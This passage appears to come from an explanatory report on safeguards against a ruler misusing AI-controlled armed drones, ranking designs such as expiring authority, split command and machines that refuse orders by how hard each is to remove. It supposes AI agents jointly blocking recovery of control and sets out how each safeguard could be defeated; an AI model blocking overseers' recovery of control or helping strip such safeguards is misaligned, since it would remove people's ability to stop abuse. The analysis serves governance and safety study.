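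One general proposal is that, for every plausible failure, the authorities should have at least one way to regain control that the agents running the system cannot block, even by working together. This method needs its own staff, power supply and login system. For armed drones, parliament might be able to withhold the daily code they need to operate, have the network operator cut the radio link, or send state police to lock the depots. Having three methods would not help if the president's allies could disable them all.

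Sahoo and Shenk worked out the results by hand and ran no experiment, so they show what such permissions allow, not what real AI agents would do. Their safeguards make a stop hard to undo, which will sometimes block a legitimate restart. They also warn that the same methods could help an incumbent stay in power. In their example the executive orders the stop, so other institutions would need their own way to stop the machines if the executive were abusing them.

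### Which designs a ruler would find hardest to remove

These designs are ranked for a country that still has independent courts, legislators or regional governments, starting with the design that would be hardest to remove. Any such ranking is partly a guess, because no government is known to have tested most of the designs on armed machines.

| Design | What the ruler would have to do |
|---|---|
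| Command split among institutions | Seize machines from people who can use them to resist |
| Expiring authority | Capture the body that renews it, or have engineers strip the lock from every machine before it lapses |
| Independent means of recovery | Find and disable all of them, or frighten everyone who could use them |
| Approval by several key-holders | Replace or threaten enough of them |
| Machines that refuse | Retrain the model or switch to another, which took the Pentagon about seven months |
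| Several suppliers | Cancel contracts, though he may have no need to |
| Minimum staffing | Suspend the rule by decree, if the machines can already run without the staff |

Expiring authority ranks above key-holders because a ruler has to win over the renewing body repeatedly, but needs the key-holders' approval only once to launch a crackdown. Staffing would rank higher if engineers made each machine physically unable to run without its operator.

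In a dictatorship the order could be nearly the reverse. A ruler who appoints the governors, judges and legislators could take over the first four safeguards without altering any machine. A foreign company's model that refuses orders might last longest, if no rival company would sell him a replacement.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. But it argues that removable safeguards could still prevent some attempts, because leaders may consider a coup only when they see a clear opportunity. It also thinks leaders have good reason to agree to limits now if they do not know who will control the machines later.

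All of these designs work only if someone builds them into the machines or the chain of command. A ruler who bought a few thousand cheap drones and had his own engineers write the software could leave out any veto over their use.
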